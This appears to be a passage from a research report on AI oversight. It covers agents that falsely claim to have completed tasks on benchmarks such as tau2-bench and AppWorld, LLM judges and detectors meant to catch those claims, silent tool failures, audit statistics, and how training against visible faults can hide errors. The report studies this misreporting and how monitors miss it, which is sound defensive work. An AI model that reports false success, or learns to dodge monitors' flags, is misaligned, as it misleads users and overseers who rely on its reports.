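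The rate may be low in telecom because the simulated customer can check whether the agent's fix has worked and contradict a false report before the task ends. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways and produced only 15 false successes.

On AppWorld, false success made up 88% of the failures with a recorded outcome at the lowest difficulty level and 70% at the highest. A user who checks only the difficult tasks would therefore miss those where a failure is most likely to be hidden.

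### Why judges miss false success, and what detectors use

Companies often monitor agents by having another language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent completed the task. On tau2-bench, Advani tried five judge models with five sets of instructions. The best combination separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Giving three of the judges the full task specification did not help.

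The judges relied too much on the agent's own words. They rated runs with confident phrases such as "all set" as much more complete than runs in which the agent reported failure, whatever the real outcome. An agent's claim of success is weaker evidence than its report of failure, which is a good sign that it did fail. Hiding the last message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so reliance on that message can't fully explain the judges' errors.

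Advani also trained simple detectors on examples of real and false success. The detectors count words and word pairs, give more weight to those that appear in few runs, and learn which ones tend to accompany a false report. On tasks outside their training data, they had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. On an easier test, a detector trained without the last message scored 0.92, almost as well as one trained only on that message, which scored 0.93.

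When a detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The best judge caught 13% of them. Advani gives the judge a precision of 58% at this setting, but nearly half of the runs in that test were false successes. At the natural rate of about 7%, only about 11% of the judge's flags would be correct.

For AppWorld, the detector used only the sequence of requests the agent had sent to the apps. False successes tended to contain many requests to read data and none to change it. An agent that has only read a list of songs can't have edited it, whatever it reports. The detector had an AUROC of 0.95 and the best judge had 0.54, but the comparison is unfair to the judges because it included only failed runs, and the task was to tell false successes from admitted failures. A judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure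 would have scored about 0.5.

These detectors need fresh examples for each type of work. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.7. The detectors also depend on surface patterns, so training an agent to avoid their flags could remove the patterns and leave the false reports, just as training on human feedback can remove the faults that raters notice.

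### Tool failures that look like success

An agent may also report a wrong result because one of its tools failed without an error message. Agents get much of their information through APIs, which let one program request data from another. If an agent misspells a filter's name in a request, some APIs ignore the filter, count every record and return the total with the code that normally means success. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found silent failures in 11 of 15 public research APIs, including a count that was 691 times too large.

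Dip and colleagues then asked agents to count how many records in a test catalogue met two or three conditions. Seven open models were right 85% of the time when the catalogue worked. When it silently returned wrong counts, they gave a wrong answer 74% of the time, and three versions of GPT-5.6 did so 70% of the time. Nothing in the catalogue's reply revealed the problem, but extra requests could. For example, an agent could check whether the number of records from Spain plus the number from elsewhere equalled the total.

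Even a warning based on such a check had little effect on the open models, which still gave wrong answers 70% of the time. Their stated confidence fell, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so someone who read the whole reply would sometimes have seen a sign of trouble that a program taking only the number would have missed. Telling the models that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers to 18%, and withholding the suspect count reduced them to 2%.

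Sometimes a tool produces an error message, but a language model turns it into ordinary prose. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case from a personal assistant in daily use. Every night, the assistant searched about 290 notes for common themes and sent its user a summary. One night, a malformed character cut a request short, and the server returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". A logging mistake saved this message where material from the notes should have been. The language model then wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, calling it a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent it to the user. All the automatic tests passed, and one of the main repairs was a tiny change that kept error messages separate from data.

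This was one of 22 incidents that Wu recorded in the same system over eight weeks. Each stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. People reading the assistant's output eventually noticed about 70% of them, often because something looked slightly odd, such as a summary that seemed shallow or a message split into two. In these cases a small visible fault led people to a hidden one. But the list includes only failures that somebody eventually found, so it can't show how many left no such clue. It also covers only one system, and the people who ran that system classified the incidents.

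### Do visible tool errors predict false success?

The closest data come from AppWorld, where Advani found that repeated attempts to change something in a failed run, such as placing the same order two or three times, were a sign that the agent would admit failure rather than falsely report success. An overseer who checked only the runs with the most error messages and retries might therefore miss false successes. The length of a run is not a consistent sign either. False successes involved fewer requests than admitted failures on the easiest tasks (23 on average, compared with 37) but more on the hardest tasks (51 compared with 34).

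An agent that receives an error message has a reason to try again or report a problem. Dip and colleagues cite one study in which hidden tool failures did more harm than explicit errors, and another in which agents made up values mainly when nothing signalled the failure. In *ABC-Bench*, models that took more turns succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87. This correlation is across different models, though, and more capable models may take more turns because they keep working on problems that weaker ones abandon.

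None of these results gives the lift, because that requires successful runs as well as failed ones. An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Runs | Failed runs | False successes | Share of failures | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retries | 1,000 | 400 | 120 | 30% | 12% |
| Without retries | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 4% |

Among failed runs, those with retries are less likely to be reported as successes. But among all runs, those with retries end in false success three times as often as those without, because they fail much more often. An overseer who doesn't yet know which runs failed needs the false-success rate among all runs, shown in the last column, and none of these studies reports it.

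Researchers could fill this gap with existing data, since the runs from tau2-bench and AppWorld are public. They would mark every run that contained a tool error or a retry, then compare how often the agent falsely reported success in marked and unmarked runs. They should also compare runs on the same task, in case difficult tasks cause both the errors and the false reports.

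## How far can an overseer rely on surface errors?

Most people who use a language model decide how far to trust it based only on the errors they notice, without calculating a lift or a hidden share. Overseers do the same unless they have a better method, so experiments on users' trust can show where unaided judgement is likely to go wrong.

### How people react to the errors they see

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how one bad translation affects trust in the system that produced it. They showed 89 American adults five machine translations of news passages, all supposedly from the same system. Everyone saw the same good translations for the first three passages and the fifth. For the fourth, 29 people saw a good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one and 28 saw a misleading one that read smoothly but said the wrong thing. After rating each passage, participants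 saw a human translation of it and could change their ratings.

Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy passage, then recovered fully after the next good one. The misleading passage lowered trust by only 0.21, which did not differ significantly from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Seeing the human translation didn't lower people's trust in the misleading passage either (3.00 before and 3.11 after).

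This was a pilot study with one passage of each kind. The researchers didn't check whether readers realized from the human translation that the machine had misled them. Readers also had some reason to distrust the clumsy passage, since half of those who had understood all the good passages misunderstood that one. But trust also dipped in all three groups after the third passage, which was accurate but apparently confusing. Readers seem to have judged the system largely by how easy its translations were to read.

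People do react to silent errors that lead them to a wrong choice, if they find out. In the museum study by Xiao and colleagues, visitors used each translation to choose between two pictures and then learned whether they had chosen correctly. Afterwards they rated their willingness to use the tool again on a scale out of 5. The average was 3.00 when the translations changed the meaning without affecting the choice, 2.90 when the changed meaning pointed to the wrong picture, and 2.81 when the translations were only clumsy. These differences are small, and outside an experiment nobody tells users which translations misled them.

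People rely less on a tool when they see it make more errors, though their reliance may not fall far enough. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Someone who didn't mind risk, and who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had just seen, would have bid up to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Between the lowest and highest failure rates, bids fell by 6 cents, while the expected reward at those rates fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected a different failure rate from the one they saw.

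Absurd errors can have a much larger effect than ordinary ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Half saw useless but understandable answers, and half saw answers that were equally useless but stranger. In the paper's example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. A reply about where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while a reply about brands of baby food is a strange one.

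The strange answers reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Of the people who saw the strange answers, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Yet parents rated most of the chatbot's answers as highly useful, so the strange mistakes discouraged people from using a tool that usually worked.

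Anthis and colleagues expected a similar pattern but didn't find one. Bids averaged $0.23 when the tool had failed on simple diagrams and $0.25 when it had failed on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. A badly drawn simple diagram may be less startling than advice about baby food in reply to a question about car seats.

### Generalising from one answer

An overseer who sees one answer also has to guess how the model will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

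For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds at all. A small language model, trained on their responses to predict when they would, predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Errors therefore influence people more than successes do, but only if people recognise them. A silent error looks like a success, so it is likely to have the same effect.

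Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight real models. For each question, let *b* be the probability that a person gives the model of being right, and let *y* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight α sets how much it matters to doubt the model when it is wrong. It corresponds to a person who uses the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

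GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379), where the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is very small for a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so the ranking may be due to chance. The level of the scores is more informative. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely the average probability people give to the model being wrong on questions it does get wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that people would give a model a just over 60% chance of being right on questions it actually fails. This was true of every model in the study. People evidently learned very little from one answer about where a model's errors were.

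In one case, people who saw Llama 2 70B calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it would get a basic sum right, but it got the sum wrong. If people rely on such guesses to decide where to use a model, a more capable model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may trust it with elementary ones too, and so get more wrong answers than with the first.

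### Skilled users see more failures

Comparing users by how many failures they report can also mislead an overseer. Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined about 21,000 ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 in *A paradox of AI fluency*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each user's skill with AI from the conversation, and a group of language models labelled the failures. As in their earlier study, a failure counts as visible if the user reacted to it, not if the text looks faulty.

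Conversations with the most skilled users contained a failure 64% of the time, compared with 24% for the least skilled. Of the most skilled users' failures, 59% were visible, 22% were invisible and the rest were mixed, while for the least skilled users 12% were visible and 86% invisible. In every 100 conversations, the most skilled users therefore had about 38 visible failures and 14 invisible ones, and the least skilled had about 3 visible and 21 invisible. A manager who ranked users by the number of problems they reported would think the least skilled group was getting the best results.

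The skilled users attempted harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for less skilled users. Fewer of their conversations were free of failure (36% against 76%), but after adjusting for complexity, length and other factors, Potts and Sudhof found that skill was associated with more success.

That adjustment is questionable. Conversations often become long because something has gone wrong and the user keeps correcting it, so comparing conversations of equal length can make persistent users look more successful than they are. The finding that skilled users' failures are more visible is also partly circular. The signs of skill included refining the model's work over several messages and questioning its answers, and a user who does those things is almost by definition reacting to failures. The lower rate of invisible failures on harder tasks is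 more interesting, but it depends on language models having labelled the failures correctly.

### What a visible failure is good for

A visible failure can justify a closer check of the answer or session in which it appears, but the absence of one doesn't show that an answer is safe. In the invented model from earlier, where hard questions cause both kinds of failure, an answer has a 9.6% chance of containing a silent error before anyone looks at it. A visible failure raises that chance to 36%, but the absence of one lowers it only to 7.7%. Most answers have no visible failure, so learning that a particular answer has none changes the estimate little.

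Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 960 of them with a silent error, and an overseer checks only the visibly faulty ones. Training then removes most of the visible failures but none of the silent errors.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visibly faulty answers to check | 680 | 80 |
| Silent errors found | 242 | 17 |
| Silent errors missed | 718 | 943 |
| Silent errors that the same number of random checks would find | 65 | 8 |

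Before training, an overseer who checks the faulty answers finds a quarter of the silent errors, or one for every 2.8 checks. Random checking would take more than ten checks per error, so it makes sense to start with the faulty answers. After training, the faulty answers are still a better place to look than a random sample, but checking all of them finds less than 2% of the silent errors. If the overseer kept the old budget of 680 checks and used the remaining 600 on randomly chosen clean answers, they would find about 74 errors in total, down from 242 before training.

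In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT explain both a right and a wrong answer to each of 12 difficult questions. Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. A contradiction was therefore an excellent reason to distrust an answer in this set, but nine of the 12 wrong answers had none. These proportions don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers had asked the model to defend wrong answers.

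People also have to act on the errors they see. When 308 participants used these answers, they agreed with wrong answers 83% of the time if the explanation was consistent and 70% if it contradicted itself. The researchers thought most people could spot the contradictions without special knowledge. An organisation that uses visible failures to trigger checks should therefore write down which failures count and who must follow them up, rather than rely on readers to become suspicious.

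### Auditing the answers that look fine

An overseer has to check some of the clean-looking answers to learn about them. The sample should be random, because an overseer who checks only suspicious answers learns nothing about the rest. The checks should use a source that the model didn't produce, such as the drug leaflet, the original text or the database.

Suppose an overseer checks 300 clean-looking answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

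*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 checks, the upper bound on the silent error rate is just under 1%, which would still allow nearly 100 silent errors in 10,000 answers. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks.

Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and recommends asking how thorough the methods of detection were. The same question applies to an audit. If the checkers catch only a share *s* of the errors in the sample, the bound rises to about 3/(*sn*). For example, if they catch 70% of errors and find none in 300 checks, the bound is 1.4%. Auditors can estimate *s* by planting known errors in the sample.

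User complaints cannot replace an audit. In the larger log that Potts and Sudhof studied earlier, a monitor that relied on complaints and corrections would have missed 79% of the failed conversations. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

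When an audit finds errors, as most will, the overseer needs an interval around the estimated rate. In the invented model before training, 300 checks of clean-looking answers would find about 23 silent errors, a rate of 7.7% with a 95% interval of 5% to 11%. Across all 9,320 clean-looking answers, that interval corresponds to between about 480 and 1,050 silent errors, and the true number is 718. After training, the same audit would find about 29 errors, with an interval of 7% to 14%. A modest audit is therefore enough to show that silent errors have not fallen along with visible failures, which are down 88%.

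The overseer can also use the audit to recalculate the lift. Before training, the lift is 4.6 (95% interval about 3.1 to 6.9). After training, it is 2.2 (1.3 to 3.8). An overseer who kept using the old figure would overestimate how strongly a visible failure predicts silent errors.

A lift measured on one model or task may not apply to another, so each new model and kind of work needs its own estimate. Even the detectors of false success described earlier became much less accurate when moved from airline to retail tasks. Companies that use a commercial model should repeat the audit when the supplier updates it, since an update can change the model's style and its accuracy by different amounts.

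A model can have a low overall error rate and still be often wrong on a dangerous subject. If a tenth of the questions are about drug doses and the model gets 10% of those wrong but everything else right, the overall error rate is only 1%. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 dose questions, and even if the model got all 30 right, the upper bound on its error rate for dose questions would be nearly 10%. A separate sample is better for any subject in which mistakes could do serious harm. Answers about the same document or from the same session also tend to be wrong together, so 300 answers from ten sessions provide much less evidence than 300 from different sessions.

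One correct answer also doesn't prove that the model will always answer that question correctly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email to obtain banking details. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An audit of live output still gives a fair estimate of the average error rate, because it samples answers in proportion to how often they occur. But if thousands of people ask the same question, some may get a rare wrong answer that the audit did not sample.

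### Checks that do not depend on appearance

Audits estimate the number of silent errors, but they find only the few in the sample. To catch more, an overseer needs checks that work on every answer and don't depend on how it reads. The best check depends on the task. A program can compare a stated dose with an official table, run code against tests the model has not seen, or check the database for a refund an agent reported. Where nothing like this is available, the overseer can use the cross-model probe to look for signs of error in a second model's internal state.

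Some popular checks are less independent than they look. People who translate their own words into a language they can't read often translate the result back and compare it with the original. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) reports that researchers still dispute how sound this method is. Translating back can introduce new errors, which cause false alarms, or undo old ones, which hides them. Another method is to ask the same questions of the original and the translation and compare the answers. Xiao and colleagues note that this has helped people decide whether a translation is safe to share, though it's unclear whether it also helps them understand the content correctly.

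Users may not check an answer even when they are given a way to do so. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, four of each participant's eight answers came with links to sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people click more.

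A reader who wants to check an answer still needs the knowledge to do so. Museum visitors who had lost points because of a mistranslation were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, but those without good Spanish did no better. An overseer should therefore build the check into the system, or assign it to someone with the knowledge and time to do it, instead of leaving it to whoever reads the answer.

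Knowing which questions are hard can also be more useful than looking for faults. In the invented model, 40% of the answers to hard questions contain a silent error. If the overseer can recognise hard questions from their subject, or from the model's record on similar ones, 680 checks of randomly chosen answers to hard questions will find about 272 silent errors. That is slightly more than the overseer would find by checking every visibly faulty answer before training. Checking hard questions is just as effective after training that only improves the appearance of answers, because that training doesn't make the questions any easier.

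It is hard to tell which problems are difficult for a model. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of 414 school maths problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but it did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. An overseer should therefore estimate difficulty from the model's own results rather than from intuition about what ought to be hard.

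### Why penalising visible failures can destroy the signal

A developer who trains a model to make fewer visible failures, hoping to reduce the silent errors that go with them, may turn some of those failures into silent errors. Suppose a draft answer gives the paracetamol limit as eight tablets in one paragraph and twelve in another. A reader who notices the contradiction will check the leaflet. If the reward depends only on consistency, the model scores equally well whether it changes the twelve to eight, which is correct, or the eight to twelve. The second change leaves the answer wrong and removes the contradiction that would have alerted the reader.

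Any reward based only on how an answer looks can make confident guessing the easiest way to improve the score, as benchmarks can when they give no credit for "I don't know". An answer with no visible errors then mostly shows that the model has learned to make its answers look right.

Training can have this effect even if nobody means to reward appearance. Kim and colleagues suggest that models explain their answers by default because they are trained on feedback from people, who prefer longer and more detailed replies. In their experiment, when answers had no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. A rater who prefers explained answers will often reward a model for giving a convincing wrong answer.

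Filtering can remove the signal even without training. Many systems rerun the model without telling the user when its output is garbled or breaks the required format. In the invented model, regenerating every visibly faulty answer until it looked clean would leave no visible failures. But 600 of the 680 faulty answers were to hard questions, and the replacements would contain silent errors at the usual rate for those questions. There would still be 960 silent errors in total, and no visible failures to help an overseer find them. If the system recorded which answers had needed a second attempt, which takes almost no extra work, checking those 680 would still find about 242 errors.

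Developers can still fix visible failures, which annoy users and are often errors in themselves. The safer way is to reward correctness, judged against checked answers, and to keep at least some of the signs that overseers rely on out of the training. An overseer should also recalculate the lift after every round of training, in case the model has indirectly learned to avoid those signs. The same caution applies to staff bonuses, because a team rewarded for fewer reported failures can earn the bonus by reporting fewer of the failures that occur.

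### When surface checks are worth the effort

Surface checks are easy to run and catch real faults, which is sometimes reason enough to use them. A program that doesn't compile is useless whether or not it also has a deeper error, and ordering software that can't read a pizza order should ask the customer again. In such cases the visible failure is itself the problem, so the check is worthwhile even if the lift is 1, meaning that visible failures don't help predict silent errors.

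Surface checks can also work well for finding silent errors while visible failures are common and informative. In Popović's study, serious visible faults covered 45% of the serious meaning errors. A check that does that well and takes little effort is worth keeping, as long as nobody treats a text that passes it as verified.

The effort needed to check for visible failures depends on who does it. Software can look for crashes, repetition or broken formatting in every answer with very little computation, so it is worth running even with a lift of 2. People take much longer. Suppose that in the invented model a person needs ten seconds to skim an answer for visible failures and five minutes to check one against a reliable source. Before training, skimming 10,000 answers and checking the faulty ones takes about 84 hours and finds 242 silent errors. Random checks would find only about 97 in the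 same time.

After training, about 34 hours of skimming and checking finds 17 silent errors, while the same time spent on random checks would find about 40. A person who reads every answer anyway, such as a doctor who asked the question, can still watch for visible failures without spending extra time. But an organisation that pays people to skim thousands of polished answers would find more silent errors by having them check a few hundred properly.
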